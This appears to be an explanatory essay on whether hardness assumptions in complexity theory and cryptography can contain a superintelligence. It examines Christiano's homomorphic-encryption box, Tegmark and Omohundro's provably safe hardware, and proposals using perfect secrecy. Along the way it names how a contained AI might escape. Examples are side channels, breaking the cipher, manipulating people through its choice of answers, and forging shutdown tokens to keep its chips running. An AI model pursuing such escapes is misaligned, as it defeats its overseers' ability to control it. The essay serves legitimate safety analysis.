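# Can Limits on Computation Guarantee the Containment of a Superintelligence?

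## What does it mean for a computation to be out of reach?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Containment means keeping it from causing certain harms, whatever its goals. Many containment proposals rely on physical isolation, monitoring or human judgement, and a sufficiently capable system might get around any of these. A smaller group relies on mathematics. Some problems seem to take so many steps that no computer could finish them before the stars burn out. An AI that had to solve one of them before it could cause harm would be unable to cause that harm, however clever it was. Cryptographers have relied on the same idea for decades. A cipher keeps a message private because anyone without the key would need far too long to read it.

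The engineer Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, proposes applying the idea to AI. Adams argues that people who want obstacles around AI should build them out of hard problems, because a hard problem is equally hard for every solver. Adams does not claim to have worked out how the idea would carry over from cryptography.

### The form of the argument

Let f be a computation, such as decrypting a certain file without the key, and let E be a harmful effect, such as the harm an AI could do with the file's contents. The argument is that if f is infeasible for the AI, E cannot occur. This is a containment guarantee, meaning a claim that an AI cannot cause a stated effect given stated assumptions.

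The argument can fail in two places. The premise about f may be false, because a fast way of computing f exists and somebody (perhaps the AI) finds it. Or the AI may be able to reach E without computing f. It might steal the key, or persuade the keyholder to open the file. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists many ways the US National Security Agency has obtained protected data without any theoretical breakthrough, including planting bugs in intercepted hardware, getting keys by subpoena or break-in, and inserting weaknesses into software. The essay ranks the exact difficulty of the underlying mathematics among the least important factors in a system's security.

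In *P ?= NP*, a survey of the central open question in complexity theory, Scott Aaronson (2017) likewise argues that a robot takeover would not be ruled out even by a proof that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast general solution. The robots would need only better rules of thumb than evolution gave humans, not a fast way to solve every such problem.

### Counting steps

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps a method takes grows with the size n of the input. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, illustrates this with multiplication and factoring. The method taught in schools multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n^2 steps, so numbers twice as long take four times the work. Finding the prime factors of a product by trying every possible divisor takes about 2^n steps. The fastest published method for ordinary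 computers, the number field sieve, takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors in the exponent. Theorists call a method efficient if its step count stays below some polynomial in n, such as n^2 or n^3, and inefficient if the count grows exponentially.

A problem that takes an impractical amount of time or memory to solve is still computable, but some problems cannot be solved by any procedure. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) applies that result to AI and concludes that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm people. The proof uses a program that does harm only after running another program to its end, so a procedure that could predict the harm could also decide whether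 the other program halts. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the proof covers only arbitrary programs, which leaves open whether people could verify a particular program they had designed for that purpose. The proof also limits what a checker can determine about an AI without limiting what the AI can do.

Most of the computations that a containment scheme would deny to an AI are possible in principle but take an impractical amount of computation. For example, trying every possibility will always find a finite key eventually. Aaronson takes another example from a letter that Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956, the problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can settle this by checking all 2^n strings of n bits, but for n = 1000 the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ended.

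Theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. Five classes matter most here. In their definitions, "polynomial time" means that the number of steps stays below some polynomial in the length of the input.

| Class | Which problems it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An ordinary computer can answer them in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time | Does this road map allow a round trip through every town exactly once? |
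| BPP | An ordinary computer with a source of random bits can answer them in polynomial time, with at least a 2/3 chance of being right on every input | Do these two algebraic formulas always agree? (Try random values.) |
| BQP | A quantum computer can answer them in polynomial time, with the same chance of being right | Does this number have a divisor between 2 and k? |
| PSPACE | An ordinary computer can answer them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can White force a win from this position, on a board of any size, within a set number of moves? |

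If an algorithm has a 2/3 chance of being right, repeating the run and taking the majority answer can make the chance of error as small as desired. Each of the five classes contains P and is contained in PSPACE. Most theorists believe that P equals BPP and that NP is larger than P. But nobody has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P, so the possibility that all five classes are equal has not been ruled out.

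### One-way functions, typical cases and reductions

RSA is a widely used encryption system whose public key contains the product of two secret primes. On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic, working with the model Claude, factored RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number of the same type. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, each 135 digits long. Anyone can check them by long multiplication, which takes about 18,000 single-digit products, and a laptop can do this in an instant. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that finding the primes took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one graphics processor does in 30 years.

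A function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse is called a one-way function. Formally, a computer can calculate f(x) from x in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time method, given f(x) for a randomly chosen x, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. "Negligible" means that, for any polynomial q, the chance falls below 1/q(n) once the input length n is large enough. The standard candidate is multiplying two large random primes. The restriction to primes matters because the product of two random whole numbers is even three times out of four, which makes 2 an easy factor to find.

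The important part of that definition is that x is chosen at random. The classes in the table concern the worst case, so a problem falls outside P if every fast method fails on some input, even if the bad inputs almost never come up. Impagliazzo, in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, observes that a problem may have no efficient worst-case algorithm and still be solvable on most instances. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is a well-known hard problem, yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities and a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the optimum. An AI can accept an error that small in practical planning, including planning to cause harm. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the general objection that hardness results do bind even a superintelligence, but they rule out only a deterministic method that handles arbitrary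 instances of a problem.

Cryptography therefore needs problems that are hard on typical inputs and a quick way to generate them together with their solutions. Both requirements go beyond P ≠ NP, the conjecture that NP is larger than P. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but the survey *Average-Case Complexity* describes the converse as a long-standing open question. Public-key systems such as RSA require still more, because the owner of the key must hold a secret that makes the inversion easy.

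A reduction from problem A to problem B is a method for solving A efficiently, given a way to solve B. For example, factoring reduces to the question in the BQP row of the table, whether a number has a divisor between 2 and k. Suppose a device answers only that question. Each question, with k set to the middle of the possible range, rules out half of the range, so about 450 questions find the smaller prime factor of an 896-bit number. A fast way to answer the yes-or-no question therefore gives a fast way to factor, and if factoring is hard, so is the yes-or-no question. Most "proofs of security" in cryptography work this way. They show that breaking a system would solve some other problem, so they are only as reliable as the belief that the other problem is hard.

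Even if P ≠ NP, a fast factoring algorithm could exist, because factoring is probably not one of the hardest problems in NP. Those are the NP-complete problems, to which every problem in NP reduces; the round-trip question in the table is one of them. A list of a number's prime factors is a short proof either that the number has a divisor below k or that it has none. If any NP-complete problem had short proofs for both yes and no answers, every problem in NP would too, and few theorists expect that.

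### Concrete cost and bits of security

Growth rates describe how the number of steps increases as inputs get longer, but a real key has a fixed length, and a method's growth rate can be a poor guide to how many steps it takes at that length. A method that takes n^1000 steps counts as efficient and one that takes 1.0000001^n steps does not, yet at n = 1000 the first needs 10^3000 steps and the second hardly more than one. Aaronson replies that such cases are rare in practice and that polynomial methods are usually usable. That is a good reason to study growth rates, but it does not guarantee that a particular cipher is secure at a particular key length.

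For that purpose cryptographers count bits of security. A system has k bits of security when the best known attack takes about 2^k steps. Take an attacker who makes 10^18 trials a second:

- 2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38, so 2^128 trials take 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe.
- 2^64 is about 1.8 × 10^19, so 2^64 trials take about 18 seconds.

Each extra bit of security doubles the work, so an attack that removes one bit halves it. A key may have far fewer bits of security than its length. Triple DES, an older cipher, has a 168-bit key, but a known attack takes about 2^112 steps, which the same attacker would finish in about 160 million years. A 3072-bit RSA key gives roughly 128 bits of security because factoring is much faster than trying every key.

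This measure depends on the best known attack, so it changes as attacks improve. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes two factoring records set within 16 days of each other. Both used the number field sieve, so the growth rate of the best method did not change. The gain came from adapting existing software to graphics processors. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November 2026 AI agents working with cryptographers also reduced the resources needed to attack 1024-bit keys. Keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2048-bit key is about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than RSA-896 with the same method, a margin of about 35 bits. Better engineering can reduce such a margin only slowly, but a better algorithm could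 remove it at once.

### Lower bounds and hardness assumptions

A lower bound is a proof that every method for solving a problem needs at least a stated amount of time, memory or communication. P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved, means that for any NP-complete problem, any program M and any polynomial p, there is an input of some length n on which M either gives the wrong answer or runs for more than p(n) steps. A strong optimiser is a system that searches for algorithms and plans better than any human or human institution. A proof of P ≠ NP would apply to any program such a system wrote, even one that no person would have thought of, because M can be any program.

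A hardness assumption is an unproved claim that no efficient method exists for solving a problem. The evidence for it is that nobody has yet published one. Adams writes that "the intractability results don't care how smart they are", which is true of theorems. But the problems Adams proposes to build with are NP-complete, and their intractability is only assumed. Adams grants that P ≠ NP is unproved but regards this as a very small gap.

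There are good reasons to think the gap is small. *A complexity theorist's (non)apology* distinguishes what the field has proved from what it accepts, much as biologists accept that there is no Loch Ness monster. In a 2012 poll of theorists and mathematicians, 126 respondents said that P ≠ NP and 9 said that P = NP. Aaronson notes that in half a century the software industry found no promising lead towards inverting arbitrary one-way functions. He gives more weight to the fact that researchers have shown thousands of problems to be NP-complete and thousands of others to be in P without finding a single problem that is both, which would have proved P = NP.

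The half-century of failure is weaker evidence when the aim is to contain a superintelligence, because it records human searches and a strong optimiser is by definition a better searcher. The missing overlap is harder to dismiss, but it bears on NP-complete problems, and factoring is probably not one of them.

The obvious remedy is to prove the assumptions, but lower bounds are hard to prove because a proof has to rule out every possible shortcut, and there are many. 3SAT, an NP-complete problem, asks whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied, where each condition involves three variables. If each condition involves only two, the problem can be solved in time proportional to its length. Even 3SAT can be solved in about (4/3)^n steps for n variables, instead of the 2^n that exhaustive search takes. A valid lower-bound proof would have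 to show why no method can save more than that.

Mathematicians do sometimes prove such limits. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. P ≠ NP remains open.

BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports a rumour, which Aaronson passed on, that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a polynomial-time factoring method for ordinary computers. The rumour likely came from a set of six AI-generated papers from Google Research, which prove how long the number field sieve, an existing factoring algorithm, takes to run. Both of Aaronson's surveys had listed this running time as a conjecture. The proof covers only that algorithm, so it neither speeds up factoring nor rules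 out a faster method. The rumour is unconfirmed, and no known theorem rules out polynomial-time factoring on ordinary computers.

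## Which AI safety schemes assume that an AI cannot compute something?

Public proposals of this kind take two main forms. Some run the AI in encrypted form, so that nothing it calculates can be read until somebody decrypts it. Others leave the AI unencrypted and put cryptographic locks on the equipment it would need to cause harm.

### The cryptographic box

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano, a cryptographer who later became an AI alignment researcher, proposed running an AI in encrypted form. He considers someone who has the code of a very capable AI and no good reason to trust it, but who wants it to solve a problem, such as designing an AI that is provably friendly to people. Removing its network connection and screen may not be enough, because a running computer gives off heat and radio waves, and it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with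 them.

The proposal uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it cannot read. Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, describes a scheme in which a worker without the decryption key can compute any function of the data, with the result still encrypted. Christiano's box applies this to an AI as follows:

1. The operators make a public key, which encrypts, and a secret key, which decrypts. They keep the secret key isolated from the machine that will run the AI.
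2. They encrypt the AI's code and any information about the world that it needs.
3. An ordinary, unencrypted interpreter runs the encrypted code. Everything the AI computes, including its answer, stays encrypted.
4. After a set time the operators destroy the AI and keep only its encrypted answer, a string of a length fixed in advance.
5. A simple checking program, the arbiter, tests the answer, also under encryption. The keyholder decrypts one bit, which says whether the answer passed.
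6. If it failed, the operators do nothing more. If it passed, they run the new, friendly AI under encryption and decrypt only its output.

The argument that the box holds is a reduction, which shows that a detectable effect of the encrypted AI could be used to break the cipher. With good encryption, it is infeasible to tell apart the encryptions of two messages of the same length without the secret key. Suppose that running the encrypted AI had an effect on the world that some feasible test could detect, and that running an encrypted harmless program of the same length did not. The test would then distinguish the two encryptions without the key, which would break the cipher. In the terms of the containment argument, f is the task of telling encryptions apart, and E is any effect that does not pass through the decrypted output.

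One commenter objected that homomorphic encryption hides only data, and that Boaz Barak and colleagues had proved that no method can disguise every program. Christiano replied that a program is data to the interpreter that runs it. The theorem does not apply here because it concerns obfuscation, where the disguised program gives readable output, while a program in the box gives only encrypted output.

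### Calculating with encrypted bits

A toy scheme shows how anyone can calculate with numbers they cannot read. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, choose a small random number r and another random number q, and compute

c = m + 2r + pq.

To decrypt c, divide it by p and look at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even remainder means 0. With p = 101:

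- Bit 1, with r = 2 and q = 7, becomes 1 + 4 + 707 = 712.
- Bit 0, with r = 1 and q = 3, becomes 0 + 2 + 303 = 305.

Someone who does not know p can still add the two ciphertexts and get 1,017. The keyholder divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 7, which is odd, so the keyholder reads 1, the sum of the two bits. Multiplying the ciphertexts gives 217,160. Dividing that by 101 leaves a remainder of 10, which is even, so the keyholder reads 0, the product of the two bits.

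Adding bits (with 1 + 1 = 0) and multiplying them are enough to build any digital circuit, and so to run any program for a fixed number of steps. The machine cannot read the encrypted bits, so it cannot use them to decide whether to skip a step, and it does the same operations whatever the data are. When a later commenter suggested that the AI might signal in Morse code by pausing, Christiano answered that an encrypted computation has no way to pause.

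The scheme can also have a public key. The keyholder publishes some encryptions of zero, such as 305, and anyone can encrypt a bit by adding one of them to it. For example, 1 + 305 = 306, which leaves a remainder of 3, so it decrypts to 1.

Errors build up as the calculation goes on. Dividing 712 by 101 leaves a remainder of 5, so multiplying three copies of 712 together should give a remainder of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. But 125 is larger than 101, so the actual remainder is 24, and the keyholder reads 0 instead of the correct answer, 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Fully homomorphic schemes avoid this with a step called bootstrapping, in which the machine runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new encryption of the same bit with a smaller error. The step is slow, and long computations need it repeatedly.

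Anyone could find a key as small as 101 by trial. The schemes in practical use rest on lattice problems instead. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in a space of very many dimensions, and a typical hard problem is to find the grid point closest to a given point off the grid. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes the usual method, which hides an encoded message using a secret key s, public randomness and a small error. All of these are polynomials whose coefficients are whole numbers modulo some q. The underlying assumption, called ring learning with errors, concerns pairs of the form

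(a, b), where b = a·s + e,

with a chosen at random and e small. Without the error e, anyone could find s by ordinary algebra. The assumption is that no efficient method can tell such pairs from pairs of random polynomials. The polynomials give the lattice extra symmetry, which makes the encryption more compact. Bootstrapping adds a second assumption, that it is safe to publish an encryption of the secret key under that same key.

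Nobody has proved either assumption, and a proof would also have to show that P ≠ NP, because secure homomorphic encryption can exist only if P ≠ NP. One commenter on Christiano's post put the chance that such encryption exists at about 75% even if P ≠ NP.

### Objections to the box

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, argued in the first comment that the box would be useful only if people could build a hostile superintelligence, could not build a friendly AI directly, and could still prove that an AI was friendly even when a hostile superintelligence had designed it. He considered this combination unlikely. The proof methods he had in mind would preserve the builders' good intentions while an AI modified itself. Proving that a finished AI from a hostile source was friendly would take much stronger methods.

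Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the main difficulty is to define friendliness in a formal language, and he agreed that "the weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine". The objection therefore limits what people could do with a boxed AI, but it doesn't show that the AI could escape. If a problem has a single correct answer that a computer can check, the arbiter can be simple and the AI has no choice about what to send. If several answers would pass, the AI can influence people by choosing among them. Christiano's follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), compares the boxed AI to a hostile genie that is kept in a bottle and can send messages only through a filter.

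Other commenters expected the superintelligence to break the cipher because people had designed it. Christiano listed ways his argument could be wrong: the laws of physics might differ from what physicists expect, a quantum computer might solve the underlying problem, or the best attack might be faster than estimated. But he said there was "no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right". This is correct, because no amount of intelligence can make a true assumption false, but it doesn't help us judge whether the assumption is true.

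The AI in the box also has a harder task than an ordinary codebreaker. One commenter suggested that it might search for messages that would encrypt to a recognisable pattern and use them to signal. Christiano replied that encryption mixes in random numbers that the AI never sees, so it cannot predict any ciphertext. Because the operators control the attacker's code this closely, he thought that mathematicians might prove the quarantine secure, without assumptions, long before they proved P ≠ NP.

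The secret key is a more practical worry, because as long as it exists, a curious keyholder can decrypt an answer that failed the test. Christiano hoped to replace it with a restricted key that opens only approved answers, but thought this was probably impossible without a quantum computer. In a later comment, Christiano mentioned credible new proposals for a form of obfuscation that would suit the purpose better but run even more slowly. Christiano added that the cryptography was fine, but no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting. Others have tried to remove the hardness assumption altogether, as in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023).

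### What encrypted computation costs

In 2010 Christiano guessed that a program would run a couple of billion times slower in the box, and hoped that research could reduce this to about 100 times. Another commenter pointed out that memory would be a particular problem. To hide which memory location a program is using, the machine has to process every location at every step, so 500 megabytes of memory would slow the program by a factor of 500 million. The commenter noted that a neural network with publicly known connections would avoid most of this slowdown, because the machine wouldn't need to hide which numbers the network combines. Today's language models are networks of this kind.

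*FHE can't save us*, first posted in 2024 and since revised, gives the main published estimate for boxing a large model. It puts the cost at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times that of the same computation without encryption and concludes that boxing is infeasible. Two of its supporting figures do not hold up:

- It says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds, against nanoseconds without encryption. That is a slowdown of billions, far outside the stated range. Systems built for AI avoid such costs by packing many numbers into one ciphertext and processing them together.
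- It estimates that the cost grows as λ^4 · 2^L, where λ measures the level of security and L is the number of operations that must happen one after another. Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers with at least seven multiplications in a row in each. The formula would put its cost above 2^224 operations, which no computer could ever finish, yet several teams have run the model on encrypted text.

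The range itself agrees with recent measurements. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running all 32 layers on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) in 366.4 seconds on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported times of 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight for the same model and prompt length.

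By a rough calculation, the 94.5-second encrypted run was about 10,000 to 20,000 times slower than processing a short prompt without encryption, which takes between 5 and 10 milliseconds. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 16 gigabytes, and an H100, which reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, can read all of it in about 5 milliseconds.

Christiano's box would need more computation than either team's system. Both teams designed their systems to hide a user's prompt from the company running the model, so they left the model's parameters unencrypted. In the box, the parameters are part of the AI, so they must be encrypted too. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* notes that multiplying two encrypted values takes substantially more computation than other encrypted operations. Both timings also cover only reading the prompt. If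 each token of the answer took another 94.5 seconds, a 10,000-token answer would take about 11 days.

Special hardware may speed up computation on encrypted data. According to The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use?*, Intel demonstrated a chip called Heracles in March 2026 that does such computation around 5,000 times faster than Intel's best general-purpose processors. The gain over graphics processors would be smaller, since they are already much faster than general-purpose processors at this task. *FHE can't save us* concedes that several breakthroughs together might reduce the slowdown to between 10 and 100 times, but argues that companies under competitive pressure would not pay even ten times as much for computing. It also warns that whoever held the keys to a boxed superintelligence would have dangerous power. Sharing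 the keys and the computation among several parties would reduce that danger but multiply the cost by another 100 or so.

These costs rule out the box for everyday use, but perhaps not for a few important questions. With a 20,000-fold slowdown, an answer that normally costs ten cents would cost $2,000, before the expense of encrypting the model. Training is harder to protect. *FHE can't save us* considers encrypting the whole of training, which is an enormous computation even without encryption. Christiano's proposal starts from a finished AI, but if that AI was trained without encryption, it has already run outside the box.

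### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose controlling an AI by restricting the equipment around it. Computer chips, drones, DNA synthesisers and other dangerous machines would act only after checking a mathematical proof that the action meets a written specification. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and release it from drones. The design software, the chips running it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

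The proposal combines cryptography, physical protection and checked proofs, and each part depends on something different.

| Part | What it does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | A device obeys only instructions signed with an authorised key | No efficient method can forge a signature without the key |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Somebody shows that a statement is true without revealing why | For the compact kinds, no efficient method can produce a convincing proof of a false statement |
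| Token-fed chips | A chip stops working unless its issuer keeps sending it digital tokens | No efficient method can forge a token, and nobody can bypass the check |
| Tamper-detecting hardware | A device deletes its keys when somebody tries to open it | The sensors detect every attack before the attacker can read the keys |
| Proof-carrying code | A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the device checks the proof before running it | The checker is correct, the hardware behaves as modelled, and the specification rules out the harm |

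The signatures, tokens and compact zero-knowledge proofs rely on hardness assumptions. For example, an AI that could forge tokens could keep its chips running after the issuer tried to shut it down. Tamper detection depends instead on physics and engineering.

Proof-carrying code needs no hardness assumption. A superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem, whether or not P = NP, and a very simple program can check a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker with only 300 lines of code, whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI could supply the proofs, so people would not need to find or understand them. Whether an arbitrary program is harmful is undecidable, but a device can avoid this problem by rejecting any program that arrives without a proof.

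Finding the proofs is difficult. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that, because a computer has finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated. This is right in principle, since checking every state would count as a proof. But a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2^n states, so a property can be true and still have no proof short enough for anyone to find or check. In 1956, Gödel raised the problem of finding a proof of at most n symbols, which is itself hard in general.

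The proposal therefore works only if forging a signature is infeasible and finding a safety proof is feasible. A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would make short proofs easy to find, but it would also make signatures easy to forge. Both conditions could hold at once, because people can design programs to be easier to prove safe, and AI has become much better at proving theorems since 2023. That year, Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in one standard collection. In November 2026, as Aaronson reported, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP.

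Yudkowsky's objection to the box also applies to the most ambitious version of this plan, in which the proofs would cover a whole superintelligent system from an untrusted source. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, because they consider the network itself too messy to verify directly. They expect the code to perform as well as the network. That is a large assumption, since the most capable AI systems are still neural networks.

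Choosing what to prove is also difficult. A commenter on Christiano's post wrote about friendly AI, "The problem isn't proving the theorems, it's choosing the axioms." Tegmark and Omohundro reply that some useful specifications are easy to write, such as a rule that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. But their virus example needs a formal definition of a biological design that is safe for humans, which is much harder to write. They acknowledge that some components do not exist yet, and that an attacker could disable a device by triggering its tamper response.

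### Barriers made of hard problems

Adams proposes surrounding AI with hard problems. Adams first objects that "intelligence" has no technical definition, so people can credit a superintelligence with any ability they like. Hardness has a definition that does not depend on who is solving the problem. Adams adds that even if nobody builds such barriers, an AI would meet hard problems everywhere, just as people do, such as planning the shortest route or packing the most valuable load.

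The principle is sound for any problem that really is intractable. But Adams calls hardness a matter of "settled theorems", and the theorems do not prove that the problems a barrier would use are hard. Even the hardness of NP-complete problems depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP, though Adams regards this gap as tiny.

P ≠ NP provides even less assurance for cryptography. The lattice problems behind homomorphic encryption, like factoring, are probably not NP-complete. A fast method for solving them could therefore exist even if P ≠ NP, and discovering one would break the cryptographic box without contradicting what experts believe about NP-complete problems. The type of computer matters too. Adams limits the argument to machines of the kind people already know how to design, but a large quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time.

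Intelligence also matters more than Adams allows. A problem that is assumed to be hard may have a fast method of solution that nobody has found, and a more intelligent searcher is more likely to find it. If no such method exists, a superintelligence is no better off than anyone else, but people who rely on a hardness assumption do not know whether one exists.

Adams says that serious people are mostly not worried that strong AI will make cryptography obsolete. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that AI codebreaking has arrived at a good time, because the world is already replacing its older public-key systems and AI can test the new ones before everyone depends on them. Green makes an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all of the hard problems, or that the world is what the theorist Russell Impagliazzo called Minicrypt, where one-way functions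 exist but public-key encryption does not.

In Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not, the signed instructions in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan could still work, because digital signatures need only one-way functions. Christiano's box could not be built, because it needs public-key homomorphic encryption.

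## Which guarantees hold even against unlimited computing power?

Some protections hold however much computing power the attacker has, a property cryptographers call information-theoretic security. They need no hardness assumption, not even the existence of one-way functions, so neither a new algorithm nor a quantum computer can weaken them. However, they require more resources than ordinary cryptography and apply to fewer tasks.

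### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message. The sender adds each bit of the key to the matching bit of the message, with 1 + 1 = 0. The receiver adds the key again, which restores the message. Suppose somebody intercepts the two-bit ciphertext 10. Any of the four possible messages could have produced it:

| Message | Key that turns it into 10 |
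|---|---|
| 00 | 10 |
| 01 | 11 |
| 10 | 00 |
| 11 | 01 |

An attacker with unlimited computing power can try all four keys, but this only produces a list of all four possible messages. The list doesn't show which one was sent, because the sender picked the key at random.

The ciphertext does not even make one message more likely than before. Suppose the attacker already thought there was a 70% chance that the message was 00, and then sees the ciphertext 10. The chance that the message is 00 and the key is 10 is 0.7 × 1/4. The chance of seeing the ciphertext 10 is 1/4 whatever the message is. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.7 again. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called this property perfect secrecy. Axiom Academy's *Perfect Secrecy* defines it to mean that the probability of a message given the ciphertext equals its probability without the ciphertext.

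Shannon also proved that no cipher can achieve this with a shorter key. Imagine a cipher with four possible messages and only two keys. Each key decrypts a given ciphertext to one message, so at most two messages could have produced it. The attacker can rule out the other two and has therefore learnt something. Perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as messages, and since there are 2^n messages of n bits, the key must have at least n bits. Hiding the 16 gigabytes of parameters in Llama-3-8B would take 16 gigabytes of random key. (Some schemes get by with less by assuming that the attacker has limited memory.)

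The sender must also never reuse the key. If the key 10 encrypts both 00 and 01, the ciphertexts are 10 and 11. Adding them cancels the key and leaves 01, so the attacker learns that the two messages differ only in their last bit.

Random secrets could also remove a hardness assumption from Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which a chip stops working unless its issuer keeps sending it tokens. The chip could store a list of random 128-bit numbers as tokens and require the next one every hour. Seeing all the earlier tokens would not help an AI guess the next, and it could test a guess only by submitting it to the chip, so faster computing would not help either. A ten-year supply would take up about 1.4 megabytes. The plan would still fail if somebody extracted the list from the chip or bypassed the check.

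### Secret sharing

Secret sharing splits a secret among several people so that a large enough group can recover it and a smaller group learns nothing. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. To share the number 5 among three people so that any two can recover it, the owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The shares are the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 0 and 3.

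The first two people can work out the slope as 0 − 8 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, and the secret as 8 − 3 = 5. On their own, the first person knows only that the line passes through height 8 at x = 1. Exactly one slope fits each of the 11 possible secrets, so that person has learnt nothing about the secret, and no amount of computation would change this. To require t people instead of two, the owner uses a random curve of degree t − 1.

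The operators of a cryptographic box could split its secret key this way, so that no single keyholder could decrypt a rejected answer. The homomorphic encryption would still depend on a hardness assumption.

People can also calculate with their shares. Suppose the same three people hold shares of the number 4, which are 6, 8 and 10, from the line y = 4 + 2x. Each person adds their two shares, giving 3, 8 and 2 modulo 11. These lie on a line that starts at 9, the sum of the secrets. Multiplication is harder, because the machines holding the shares have to exchange messages. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson proved in 1988 that a group of machines can carry out any computation like this without a hardness assumption, provided that all of them follow the protocol and fewer than half pool what they see. If some may cheat, they must number fewer than a third.

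An AI could in principle run on secret shares split across several machines, so that no single machine holds anything readable. But the machines would have to communicate throughout the computation, and their operators would have to prevent them from combining their shares.

### The plan for a perfectly secret box

Lysandre Terrisse proposed a box that would need only one machine. According to *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, an encryption scheme by the computer scientist Min Liang can run any program on encrypted data with perfect secrecy and no computational assumption. It makes the program at most three times slower, while ordinary homomorphic encryption makes it at least 10,000 times slower. The scheme works only on a quantum computer. Terrisse planned to write the box in OpenQASM, a language for quantum programs, and to have a computer check the proof of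 secrecy.

The description matches a scheme in *Symmetric quantum fully homomorphic encryption with perfect security* (Liang, 2013). The scheme uses a quantum version of the one-time pad, with two random key bits for each qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. To run a program on the encrypted qubits, the machine replaces each elementary operation, or gate, with a version adjusted to the key. For example, a rotation through an angle θ becomes a rotation through −θ if a certain key bit is 1. Each single-qubit gate is replaced by one gate, but one kind of two-qubit gate is replaced by as many as three. The threefold slowdown refers to this increase in the number of gates.

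However, the machine needs the key to choose the adjusted gates. Liang acknowledges that anyone who runs the program for the keyholder must have the key and can therefore decrypt the data. This scheme would put the secret key inside the machine that runs the AI, but Christiano's box begins by isolating the key from that machine. The proof of perfect secrecy covers only an observer who sees the encrypted qubits but not the adjusted gates. The scheme therefore does not provide the box Terrisse wanted.

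Ordinary bits show why it is hard to do without the key. Encrypt the bits a and b with key bits k and l, giving a + k and b + l. Their sum is (a + b) + (k + l), so the keyholder can decrypt it with k + l and the machine needs no key. Their product is

ab + al + bk + kl.

To get ab, the keyholder would have to remove al + bk, which depends on the secret data as well as on the key.

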